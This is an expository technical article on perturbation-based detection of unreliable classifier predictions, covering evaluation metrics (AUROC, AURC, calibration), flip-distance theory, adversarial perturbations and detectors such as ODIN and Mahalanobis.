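# Detecting unreliable neural network predictions by perturbing inputs and internal representations

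## What the detector must catch and how it is scored

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list, along with a number that most users read as its confidence. That number can be high even when the label is wrong. A detector of unreliable predictions is a separate procedure that gives each prediction its own confidence score, which is higher when the prediction is more likely to be right. Users can then decide whether to accept the prediction, reject it or pass the case to a person. Some detectors use only the network's output. Perturbation-based detectors make a small change to the input, the internal activations or the weights, and use the size of the network's response as evidence of whether the prediction is reliable. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) introduced ODIN,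 an early example for images, and later work applies the idea to language models.

A case from Reno, Nevada, shows that such a number can influence an arrest. In September 2023, face-recognition software at a casino matched a truck driver to a man the casino had banned. In bodycam footage quoted in Our Town Reno's *City of Reno Now Faces Possible Liability*, the arresting officer concedes that the driver could have a double, then cites the software's 100% match. The driver has sued the city, and court filings described in IBTimes UK's *Innocent Man Sues City After AI Misidentification Leads to Arrest* allege that he was detained for hours. A match score measures how similar two faces are, which is not necessarily the probability that the match is right.

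Passing a doubtful case to a person helps only if that person's decision reaches whoever acts on it. At a school in Baltimore County, security software flagged a student's bag of crisps as a gun. According to Campus Security Today's *One Incident Shows How AI Still Isn’t the Perfect Solution* (2025), the district's security department reviewed and cancelled the alert, but the principal did not know this and asked the school's resource officer to intervene. The officer called the police, and the student was put on his knees in handcuffs.

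### Kinds of unreliable prediction

A prediction can be unreliable in several ways, and a detector built for one can miss another. The simplest case is a wrong label on an ordinary input. *RAT* (Yan and Weng, 2025) defines misclassification detection as finding the inputs $x$ whose predicted class $\hat{y}(x)$ differs from the true class $y$.

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection instead targets inputs from a source unlike the training data. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with a classifier that separates apes from bears. An ape of a breed absent from the training set is unfamiliar, but "ape" is still the correct answer. If the input is a meerkat, neither answer is correct. The meerkat is near-OOD because it is at least an animal, while a photograph of a house number is far-OOD. The literature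 calls a change that leaves the labels valid a covariate shift, and a change that brings in new classes a semantic or new-class shift. Neighbouring fields have their own names for similar tasks, which *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) separates mainly by how many known classes there are and whether the training data may already contain abnormal cases.

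Predictions can also be unreliable when the input is familiar. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) examined photographs that fit more than one label in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. These photographs come from the same source as the training data, but the networks' outputs on them were so uncertain that standard scores could hardly separate them from images of new classes. They also trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. A detector that measures distance between internal features did barely better than guessing, because the training task didn't require features that distinguish dogs from cats.

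False answers from a language model are a different problem. The model builds its answer one token (a word or part of one) at a time, choosing each from a probability distribution over its vocabulary. These probabilities measure how likely the wording is, not whether the answer is true. The model can therefore answer an ordinary question fluently but falsely, and it may give a true reply a low probability because there are several other ways to phrase it. Testing a detector also requires deciding which replies count as false, usually by comparing them with reference answers. Lastly, an adversary may have altered the input to mislead the network. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021) surveys such attacks.

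Readers of a published result therefore need to know which label the researchers used. Jaeger and colleagues complain that many OOD researchers say they aim to detect a classifier's failures but then test for outliers instead. A detector scores higher on such a test by rejecting every unfamiliar ape, including those the classifier got right.

### Logits, softmax, hidden states and gradients

A network computes in layers. The vector of activations that a layer produces is a hidden state, or representation; in a language model each token has one at every layer. The last layer turns the final hidden state into logits, one raw score $z_k$ per class or token, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

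$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Softmax converts logits of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. Raising the first logit from 2 to 4 raises its probability to about 94%. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, attribute much overconfidence to the fast growth of the exponential function in softmax. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, it gave its chosen digit an average probability of 91%.

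Their baseline detector nonetheless uses this number, the maximum softmax probability (MSP). MSP is $\max_k p_k$, the probability of the top answer, and it requires no computation beyond the prediction itself. Jaeger and colleagues compared it with methods from several research fields and found none that outperformed it across a realistic range of failures.

A gradient lists how fast a function's single numeric output changes with each of its inputs. Training uses the gradient of a loss with respect to the weights. The usual loss for classifiers is cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, which is small when the network gives the label $y$ a high probability. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes this gradient, can also compute the gradient with respect to the input or a hidden state while the weights stay fixed. That gradient shows which small changes to a pixel or an activation would raise the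 loss.

### Adversarial perturbations

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a classifier output a chosen wrong label. They approximated it with a numerical optimiser that kept every pixel in its legal range. For every network and sample they tried, they found a change that was hard to see. On handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1, changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced one small network's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits almost unreadable to people, yet about half were still classified correctly.

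So the direction of a perturbation can matter much more than its size. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explain this with a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of pixels. Take 784 pixels, let every weight have magnitude 0.5, and move each pixel by 0.01 in the direction that its weight favours. The shifts all add up, and the output moves by $784 \times 0.5 \times 0.01 = 3.92$. Choose the directions at random instead and most of the shifts cancel, leaving a typical movement of 0.14. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they behave linearly enough for the same trick to work. Their fast gradient sign method needs one step:

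$$\eta = \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

Here $J$ is the loss, $\theta$ the weights, $\nabla_x$ the gradient with respect to the input, and $\epsilon$ the amount each pixel changes. Adding $\eta$ to $x$ gives the adversarial image. With $\epsilon = 0.25$, one network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images of handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The title of a 2026 paper, *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, suggests that the weakness persists.

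A detector cannot use this step directly because the true label $y$ of a new input is unknown. Yan and Weng use the predicted label $\hat{y}$ instead. A step along $+\eta$ then lowers the network's support for $\hat{y}$, and a step along $-\eta$ raises it.

### The common procedure

Perturbation-based detectors differ in what they disturb and how, but most follow the same sequence:

1. Run the network on $x$ and record the prediction.
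2. Add a perturbation to the input, a hidden state or the weights.
3. Compute the output again. After a change to a hidden state, only the layers above it need to run.
4. Turn the difference between the outputs into a confidence score $C(x)$.
5. Accept the prediction if $C(x) \geq \tau$, where $\tau$ is a threshold fixed in advance; otherwise reject it or pass it to a person.

Suppose two photographs both receive 90% for "cat". After the same small perturbation, the first still has 88% and the second has 55%. If the score is the probability of "cat" after the perturbation, a threshold of 0.7 accepts the first and rejects the second, although their MSPs were identical. Yan and Weng's detector instead estimates how large the perturbation must be to change the predicted class, and uses that size, the robust radius, as the score.

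### Measuring how well a score ranks

Testing a detector requires predictions already known to be reliable or unreliable. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen reliable case scores above a randomly chosen unreliable one, with ties counting half. Suppose two correct answers score 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.2. Of the four pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, only 0.6 and 0.7 are in the wrong order, so the AUROC is 75%, compared with 50% for guessing.

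FPR@95, the false positive rate at 95% acceptance, is the share of unreliable cases the detector accepts at a single threshold, set so that it accepts 95% of the reliable cases. Li and colleagues tested MSP and similar output-based scores on 14 ImageNet classifiers, using images from other sources as the unreliable cases. FPR@95 averaged more than 60%.

Neither metric depends on how common errors are, which matters to anyone who must review the rejected cases. Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier misclassified 169 of 10,000 test images (1.69%). A threshold that accepts 95% of the correct predictions rejects about 490 of them. Even a detector with a perfect FPR@95 of zero would therefore raise nearly three false alarms for every real error.

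The risk-coverage curve brings the classifier's accuracy back in. Coverage is the share of predictions that the detector accepts, and selective risk is the error rate among those accepted. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, write the latter as

$$R(\tau) = \frac{\sum_i \ell_i \, \mathbb{I}[C(x_i) \geq \tau]}{\sum_i \mathbb{I}[C(x_i) \geq \tau]}$$

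where $\ell_i$ is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage, and lower is better. For the same four answers:

| Scores accepted | Coverage | Errors accepted | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 25% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9, 0.7 | 50% | 1 | 1/2 |
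| 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 | 75% | 1 | 1/3 |
| all four | 100% | 2 | 1/2 |

The average is 0.333. A perfect ranking would give 0.208 rather than zero because half of the answers are wrong. Papers often report AURC multiplied by 1,000.

This dependence on accuracy is useful when a method alters the classifier. Jaeger and colleagues re-tested ConfidNet, an added network that learns to estimate the probability of the true class. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small photographs, ConfidNet had a better AUROC than a baseline that averages softmax outputs over runs with random units switched off. But the baseline's training made the classifier more accurate, and the baseline had the better AURC.

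The same benchmark measures how detecting unfamiliar inputs differs from detecting wrong predictions. With a vision transformer (a common image architecture) trained on CIFAR-100, Jaeger and colleagues compared MSP with a Mahalanobis score, which measures how far an input's features lie from those of the nearest known class. MSP had the lower (better) AURC on ordinary test images, at 14.2 against 21.4 (all values times 1,000), and on unseen sub-classes of known classes, where a correct answer is still possible, at 70 against 158. The Mahalanobis score did better only on some sets of new classes, with 219 against 238 for MSP on CIFAR-10 and 222 against 255 on TinyImagenet, another set of small photographs. It did worse on the house numbers of the SVHN set, with 470 against 456.

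AURC also has a flaw, which is that it gives too much weight to errors made with high confidence. An error ranked first is accepted at every level of coverage, and at low coverage it is averaged with few other predictions. With four predictions, an error in first place adds about eight times as much to AURC as an error in last place. Traub and colleagues, some of whom had recommended AURC two years earlier, propose a replacement called AUGRC. It divides the number of accepted errors by the number of all predictions instead of accepted ones, which cuts that ratio to four. Switching to AUGRC changed the order of the competing methods on five of six datasets. A small difference in AURC between two methods may therefore come from a few confident errors.

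The baseline also needs checking, because rounding can lower its score. Jaeger and colleagues found that standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds many high softmax probabilities to exactly 1, which loses their order. For the vision transformer on CIFAR-10, MSP's AUROC was 85.9% in 32-bit arithmetic and 94.9% in 64-bit. A new detector that only matched the 64-bit baseline would appear to beat the 32-bit one by nine points.

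### Ranking and calibration

All these metrics use only the order of the scores. Calibration concerns their values: of the predictions scored at 80%, about 80% should be right. To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), the tester sorts $N$ predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gaps between accuracy and mean confidence, weighting each bin by its size $n_b$:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\left|\mathrm{acc}(b) - \mathrm{conf}(b)\right|$$

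The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A multi-class version sums the squared differences over all classes. Both versions require a score that can be read as a probability, which a robust radius cannot be.

In a hypothetical set of ten answers, five are correct and five are wrong. Detector A scores every correct answer 0.99 and every wrong one 0.98. Its ranking is perfect, with an AUROC of 100%, but all ten scores fall in the top bin, where the mean confidence is 98.5% and the accuracy is 50%, so the ECE is 48.5%. Detector B scores every answer 0.5. Its ECE is zero, but its AUROC is 50%, which makes it useless for choosing which answers to check. The Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.48 for A and 0.25 for B, so B gets the better score. Traub and colleagues object to the Brier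 score in this setting because it mixes ranking with calibration.

A's fault is also easier to fix than B's. Jaeger and colleagues calibrate scores that are not probabilities with Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve from score to probability on labelled examples. An increasing curve of this kind could bring A's values close to the truth without changing their order. No curve helps B, because it would map B's ten equal scores to the same probability.

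## Why the response to a perturbation can reveal an unreliable prediction

A perturbation-based detector can improve on maximum softmax probability (MSP) only if predictions with the same confidence respond differently to the same perturbation. Their response depends largely on how far the input is from the nearest point where the predicted class changes. Treating the network as linear near the input gives a first-order estimate of that distance.

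### The logit gap and its slope

Let $c$ be the predicted class and $j$ a rival class. The logit gap between them is $g_j(x) = z_c(x) - z_j(x)$, and the answer changes when the gap to some rival falls to zero. A small perturbation $\delta$ changes the gap to roughly

$$g_j(x+\delta) \approx g_j(x) + \nabla g_j(x) \cdot \delta$$

Among all perturbations of length $r$, the one pointing directly against the gradient shrinks the gap fastest, by $r\,\|\nabla g_j(x)\|$. The gap therefore closes at a distance of about

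$$r_j \approx \frac{g_j(x)}{\|\nabla g_j(x)\|}$$

The distance to a changed answer is thus the logit gap divided by its slope. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) uses this rule, which is exact when the logits are linear functions of the input, and takes the smallest distance $r_j$ over all rival classes. The class with the smallest distance need not be the runner-up. Suppose the runner-up trails by 2 with a slope of 1, and the third class trails by 3 with a slope of 4. The answer changes to the runner-up at a distance of 2, but to the third class at a distance of 0.75.

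Confidence depends only on the gaps, while the flip distance also depends on the slopes. For example, if a two-class network labels two photographs with a gap of 3, its confidence in both labels is 95.3%. If the slopes are 1.5 and 6, the flip distances are 3/1.5 = 2 and 3/6 = 0.5, so an adversarial perturbation of length 1 would change only the label of the second photograph.

Length here means the Euclidean norm. If a detector instead limits the largest change to any one pixel, the divisor becomes the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components. Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method limits perturbations this way.

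In a real network the slope changes along the way. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore take a step, recompute the gradients and repeat until the class changes. The perturbation they find is an upper bound on the true distance, because a shorter one may exist. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, prove a lower bound. They replace the slope at $x$ with the largest slope anywhere in a ball $B(x,R)$ of radius $R$ around it:

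$$r_{\text{safe}} = \max_{R>0}\,\min\left\{\min_{j\neq c}\frac{g_j(x)}{\max_{y\in B(x,R)}\|\nabla g_j(y)\|},\; R\right\}$$

No perturbation shorter than $r_{\text{safe}}$ can change the class. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, states a similar guarantee using a Lipschitz constant, which bounds the slope over the whole input space. This global bound can be very loose. In Hein and Andriushchenko's experiments, local bounds on the slope were up to eight times smaller than global ones, which makes the guaranteed radius larger.

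### Two classes and a linear output layer

In one simple case the flip distance is only another way to write the confidence. Suppose that a network has two classes and that a detector perturbs its final hidden state $h$. The output layer is linear, with weights $w_k$ and offsets $b_k$, so the gap is

$$g(h) = (w_1 - w_2)\cdot h + b_1 - b_2$$

Its slope is $\|w_1 - w_2\|$, which is the same for every input. What follows is derived from the gap-over-slope rule rather than taken from the literature.

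Suppose a two-class linear classifier has weight vectors whose difference has norm 1.5. An input with a logit gap of 3 then has a flip distance of $3/1.5 = 2$, and softmax gives its top answer a probability of $1/(1+e^{-3}) = 0.953$. For any input at distance $r$ from the boundary, the confidence is $1/(1+e^{-1.5r})$, which rises with $r$. Ranking predictions by flip distance therefore gives the same order as ranking them by confidence, so AUROC, FPR@95 and AURC are identical, and perturbing the input takes extra computation without improving detection.

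Other ways of measuring the response don't help either. A gradient step of length 1 reduces every gap by 1.5, so their order doesn't change. Random noise changes the answer with a probability that depends only on the gap. Scoring predictions by the drop in the top answer's probability can even make the ranking worse. The same gradient step lowers a prediction with a gap of 0 from 50% to 18%, and one with a gap of 1.5 from 82% to 50%. Both drop by 32 points, so this score can't distinguish a 50% prediction from an 82% one.

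### What more classes and nonlinear layers change

With more than two classes, the slope can differ between pairs of classes even if the output layer is linear. Suppose the weight-difference norm is 1.5 between classes 1 and 2, and 0.5 between classes 1 and 3. The network assigns photographs A and B to class 1. For A, the gap is 3 to class 2 and 13 to class 3; for B, these numbers are swapped. Both predictions have a confidence of 95.3%, but the flip distance is 2 for A and 6 for B.

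The flip distance distinguishes A from B, which MSP cannot do. But this distance is a function of the logits and the fixed weights, so a probe that reads all the logits could learn to make the same distinction without any perturbation. We would need labelled data to tell whether A is actually more likely to be wrong than B.

Nonlinear layers between the perturbation and the output let the slope vary from input to input, even with two classes. Sengupta and Anastasio (2026), in *Input-Dependent Fisher Information for Local Sensitivity Analysis of Medical Image Classifiers*, measure the response by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For two classes and a small perturbation, their equations combine to

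$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, p_1 p_2 \left(\nabla g(x)\cdot\delta\right)^2$$

The factor $p_1 p_2$ depends only on confidence, falling from 0.25 for a 50% prediction to 0.045 for a 95.3% one. Any information the response provides beyond confidence must therefore come from the gradient. The formula holds only near the input. Sengupta and Anastasio warn that a larger perturbation may not change confidence steadily, because the result also depends on the perturbation's sign, the class margins and the network's curvature.

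### Gradient and random directions

By the same formula, a small perturbation at right angles to $\nabla g$ does not change a two-class output to this order of approximation. With $C$ classes, at most $C-1$ independent directions change the output. One of Sengupta and Anastasio's tasks uses retinal scans of 256 × 256 pixels and three classes, so near any one scan, at most two of the 65,536 independent directions change the output.

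A random direction in such a space is almost at right angles to any given direction. The squared components of a random unit vector in $d$ dimensions sum to 1, so by symmetry each averages $1/d$. The component along the gradient therefore has a typical (root-mean-square) size of $1/\sqrt{d}$. In 4,096 dimensions this is 1/64, so a gradient step changes the gap, to first order, about 64 times as much as a typical random step of equal length.

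Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, prove the corresponding result for distances. Along a random direction, a linear classifier's answer typically changes at a distance on the order of $\sqrt{d}$ times the shortest distance that changes it. The result extends to nonlinear classifiers if the decision boundary, the surface on which the answer changes, is only slightly curved. The distance along a single random direction can be far from this typical value because the direction may be almost parallel to the boundary. With the theorem's error parameter at 0.05, the bounds for one direction are about 0.3 and 33 times the typical value.

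An intermediate option is to draw a random subspace of $m$ dimensions and search it for the shortest perturbation that changes the class. Fawzi and colleagues show that this perturbation is about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times as long as the shortest one in the full $d$-dimensional space. With 1% of the dimensions, it is only about ten times as long.

How large random noise must be to change a prediction, relative to an adversarial perturbation, also depends on the type of noise. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, obtain the factor $\sqrt{d}$ for Gaussian noise that is equally strong in every direction. Noise concentrated along the directions that the classifier uses needs less total strength. The ratio also depends on how often the noise must change the prediction. For a rate of 1% and a linear classifier with 2,500 inputs, *Analysis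 of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) finds that the noise must be at least 15 times as large as the adversarial perturbation, compared with $\sqrt{2500} = 50$ times for a typical draw. Trained networks behave similarly. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) reports that the boundary lies far from a typical sample in most random cross-sections of the input space.

A weak response to random perturbations can still be informative. By the argument above, the root-mean-square change in the gap over many random draws of length $r$ is $r\,\|\nabla g\|/\sqrt{d}$, which is proportional to the slope that a gradient step measures. About 50 draws, each requiring an extra run of the network, would estimate this slope to within roughly 10%. Computing the gradient takes only one backward pass, but random draws also work when the tester has no access to gradients.

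### No information beyond the model and the input

Once the network and the perturbation procedure are fixed, a perturbation score $S$ is just a computation on the input $x$. Random noise doesn't alter this, because noise drawn independently of the case contains no evidence about the correct label. By the data-processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory, no computation on data can increase the information they hold about an unknown quantity. If $Y$ records whether the prediction is right, then for a fixed network

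$$I(Y; S) \leq I(Y; x)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. Applying the theorem to detectors in this way is an inference, not a result that the works above report.

The same limit applies to MSP, which discards a lot of information by reducing an entire image to one number. A perturbation score can beat MSP by exposing some of that information, but it cannot beat every score computable from the same network and input. Anyone judging a new detector should therefore compare it with probes that take the logits and hidden states directly as input, as well as with MSP. If the detector trains a probe on the perturbation responses, the training labels add information, so the competing probes should be trained with the same labels.

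The layer that the detector perturbs also limits which errors it can find. If two photographs produce identical final hidden states but only one prediction is right, perturbing that hidden state cannot distinguish the right prediction from the wrong one. Li and colleagues' network was close to this case, since its features barely separated dogs from cats. Perturbing the pixels might still produce different responses, because the change passes through earlier layers, where the two photographs have different representations.

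### Wrong answers far from any boundary

A detector needs stability to differ from confidence, and it also needs unreliable predictions to change under smaller perturbations than reliable ones. Training gives some reason to expect this on average. Hein and Andriushchenko point out that the cross-entropy loss rewards a large gap between the true class's score and the other classes' scores, but only for training examples. Some errors also occur because training has put a boundary slightly in the wrong place, leaving the input just on the wrong side. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that moving such an input across the nearest boundary may correct the answer.

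For unfamiliar images, Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection*, state the assumption as an inequality between averages:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{OOD}}[\Delta(x)] > \mathbb{E}_{\text{familiar}}[\Delta(x)], \qquad \Delta(x) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \epsilon} |C(x) - C(x+\delta)|$$

Here $C$ is the confidence score, and $\epsilon$ limits the change to each pixel. Such an inequality does not guarantee a useful detector. Suppose every familiar image shifts by 0.10, while half of the unfamiliar ones shift by 0.40 and half by 0.02. The unfamiliar images shift by 0.21 on average, so the inequality holds, but a detector that ranks images by shift has an AUROC of 50%.

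Chen and colleagues support the inequality with measured shifts on a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist adversarial perturbations. They also prove that such training sets a minimum for the average confidence on familiar images after perturbation. If the average loss under the worst perturbation stays below $\mathcal{E}$, this average stays above $e^{-\mathcal{E}}$, which is about 0.90 when $\mathcal{E}$ is 0.1. The proof assumes that the true class has the highest probability, and it sets no maximum for unfamiliar images.

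The assumption can fail on a familiar kind of input. Suppose a linear classifier with a weight norm of 1.5 separates ships from lorries only by how blue the picture is. A ship at sea has a gap of 3, so its flip distance is 2. A lorry in front of a bright blue wall has a gap of 4.5, so the classifier calls it a ship with 98.9% confidence, and its flip distance is 3. The wrong answer is both more confident and more stable than the right one. Hein and Andriushchenko's bound is exact for a linear classifier, and it guarantees that no perturbation shorter than 3 can change the lorry's classification, whether or not that classification is right.

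Correct answers are also often close to a boundary. On the image classifier GoogLeNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues changed the answer with perturbations whose norm averaged 0.19% of the image's norm. A detector therefore has to rely on differences between small distances. Yan and Weng's detector works only if wrong predictions tend to have smaller robust radii than correct ones, which has to be measured.

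### High confidence far from the training data

For many networks, the assumption also fails on inputs very unlike the training data. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) study networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which keep positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each one every logit is a linear function plus a constant, $z_k(x) = v_k \cdot x + a_k$.

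The proof multiplies an input $x$ by a growing factor $\alpha$, which moves it outwards along a straight line. The regions are convex, so a line that leaves one can never re-enter it. Since there are finitely many regions, the line eventually stays in one of them, where

$$z_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\, v_k\cdot x + a_k$$

From there, the gap between the logit of the class with the largest $v_k \cdot x$ and each other logit grows at a constant rate, so that class's softmax probability approaches 1. The theorem holds for almost every $x$, provided that no region has two classes with the same $v_k$. Hein and colleagues consider this condition very weak for a normally trained network.

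The proof, though not the theorem itself, implies that inputs far enough from the training data look more reliable to perturbation-based detectors as they move farther away. In the last region, the gap grows with $\alpha$ while the slope $\|v_c - v_j\|$ stays constant, so the gap divided by the slope, which is the first-order estimate of the flip distance, also grows. With a gap of $3\alpha$ and a slope of 1.5, doubling $\alpha$ from 1 to 2 raises this estimate from 2 to 4 and the confidence from 95.3% to 99.8%. For almost every direction, the edges of the region also get farther away, so the true flip distance increases too.

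To test the theorem, Hein and colleagues scaled up images of random noise until the network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for SVHN. Most of the scaled images are invalid because pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, and the theorem does not directly apply within those limits. But when they moved the scaled noise back into the valid range, all four networks still had confidence above 95% on at least 98.7% of the images.

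Temperature scaling, which divides all logits by a constant before softmax, does not solve the problem. ODIN combines it with an input perturbation, but Hein and colleagues note that this perturbation moves the input towards higher confidence. They had partial success training networks to give low confidence on noise images and their adversarially perturbed neighbours, which raised the median factor for CIFAR-10 from 8.1 to 45.3 but left it at 9.9 for CIFAR-100.

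Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, extend the result to inputs with a single extreme feature and to several other measures of uncertainty, including disagreement among several networks. They are partly concerned with hospital data, where measurements, unlike pixel values, have no fixed maximum. On synthetic data, they found that small input perturbations changed the network's uncertainty less and less as inputs moved away from the training data, except near decision boundaries. A detector that treats a weak response as a sign of reliability would accept many of these inputs.

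Hein and colleagues' theorem covers fully connected, convolutional, residual and pooling layers with ReLU or similar units. It does not cover attention or layer normalisation, which most language models use, because neither is piecewise linear. It also does not apply to radial basis function networks, whose logits are sums of bump-shaped functions centred on the training examples. Hein and colleagues prove that these networks give all classes nearly equal probabilities far from the data. For networks without that property, a detector can measure the distance to the training data separately. *An Ambiguity Measure for Recognizing the Unknowns in Deep Learning* (Yousefzadeh, 2023) proposes combining the flip distance in the last hidden layer with the distance to the convex hull of each class's training examples (the smallest convex region that contains them).

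## Perturbing the input to detect unfamiliar images

Two methods for detecting unfamiliar images change the pixels in opposite directions. ODIN, from 2017, takes one small step that raises the network's top score, and it works if the score rises more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones. PRO (perturbation-rectified OOD detection), which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2025, takes several steps that lower the score, and it works if the score falls more for unfamiliar images. Neither method requires retraining the network.

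### ODIN raises the score

In *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, Liang, Li and Srikant combine an input perturbation with temperature scaling:

$$S_k(x;T) = \frac{e^{z_k(x)/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j(x)/T}}$$

For each image, ODIN does the following:

1. Run the network on $x$, compute the softmax at temperature $T$, and note the top class $c$.
2. Backpropagate to get the gradient of $\log S_c(x;T)$ with respect to the pixels.
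3. Move every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the score: $\tilde{x} = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x \log S_c(x;T)\right)$.
4. Run the network on $\tilde{x}$ and take the highest softmax probability, at the same temperature, as the confidence score.
5. Accept the image if the score exceeds a threshold. The label still comes from the original image.

The procedure takes two forward passes and one backward pass. Step 3 is the fast gradient sign method, except that it reverses the direction of the perturbation and uses the predicted class instead of the true one.

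The temperature is often 1,000, which makes the scores useless as probabilities. In a ten-class network whose top logit is 10 above all the others, the top probability is 99.96% at $T=1$ and 10.09% at $T=1000$. The temperature also changes how images rank. At $T=1$ the score depends mostly on the gap between the top two logits, while at a high temperature it depends almost entirely on the average gap between the top logit and the rest. Suppose a photograph of a dog gets logits of 10 for dog, 9 for cat and −4 for lorry, and an unfamiliar image gets 6, 4 and 4. MSP is higher for the unfamiliar image, at 79% against 73%. At $T=1000$ the dog scores higher, at 33.50% against 33.38%, because its average gap is 7.5 and the other image's is 2. Liang and colleagues found that familiar images tend to have larger average gaps, and that raising the temperature beyond about 100 brought little further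 benefit.

The input step adds a second source of information. To first order,

$$\log S_c(\tilde{x};T) \approx \log S_c(x;T) + \epsilon\,\|\nabla_x \log S_c(x;T)\|_1$$

so each image gains in proportion to the sum of the absolute values of its gradient. On a DenseNet (a convolutional network) trained on CIFAR-10, this sum was larger for familiar images than for most unfamiliar ones. It also tended to be larger when the two had the same score, which is the comparison that matters, because only there does the step tell the detector something that the score doesn't. A very large $\epsilon$ made detection worse, probably because the first-order approximation no longer held.

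ODIN's original gains were large. With the CIFAR-10 DenseNet and patches cropped from Tiny ImageNet as the unfamiliar images, it cut FPR@95 from 34.7% with MSP to 4.3%. With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100 and whole Tiny ImageNet images shrunk to fit, FPR@95 fell from 82.2% to 44.3%. However, Liang and colleagues chose the temperature and step size separately for each unfamiliar dataset, using 1,000 of its images, and people who deploy a detector rarely have such a sample in advance.

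The same paper contains an early sign that the method works less well on near-OOD images. Liang and colleagues trained a DenseNet on 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes and used images from the other 20 as the unfamiliar ones. The method reduced FPR@95 only from 84.1% to 81.1% on these images, compared with a drop from 72.9% to 22.7% for the same network on cropped Tiny ImageNet patches.

### Two methods that borrowed the step

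The Mahalanobis detector, introduced in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018), applies the same kind of step to a distance between features. Let $f_\ell(x)$ be the hidden state at layer $\ell$, $\mu_{\ell,c}$ its average over training images of class $c$, and $\Sigma_\ell$ a covariance matrix shared by all classes. The score at that layer is

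$$M_\ell(x) = \max_c\; -\left(f_\ell(x)-\mu_{\ell,c}\right)^\top \Sigma_\ell^{-1} \left(f_\ell(x)-\mu_{\ell,c}\right)$$

The detector finds the nearest class, moves every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction that brings the features closer to that class, and recomputes $M_\ell$ on the changed image. A logistic regression then combines the scores from all layers. The step size needs tuning here too, and *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) tries eleven values from 0 to 0.2.

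Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020) quote the original results for both detectors in *Generalized ODIN*. For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on shrunken Tiny ImageNet pictures, FPR@95 was 13.4% for the Mahalanobis detector and 57.4% for ODIN, with both tuned on unfamiliar images. These figures are for each detector as a whole, so they don't show how much perturbing the input contributed.

Generalized ODIN keeps the input step but chooses its size using familiar images alone. It also replaces the output layer. Hsu and colleagues argue that softmax gives the probability of a class on the assumption that the image is familiar. An image might have a probability of only 0.1 of being familiar and 0.09 of being both familiar and a dog, yet softmax would report 0.09/0.1 = 90% for dog. They therefore build each logit as a quotient,

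$$z_k(x) = \frac{h_k(x)}{g(x)}$$

where $h_k$ measures how well the features match class $k$ and $g$ is a learned number between 0 and 1. The hope is that training will make $h_k$ behave like the 0.09 and $g$ like the 0.1, although nothing in the loss forces it to. The usual score is the largest $h_k$. Unlike ODIN, this method requires training the network with the new output layer, which lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 77.0% to 75.9% for a DenseNet.

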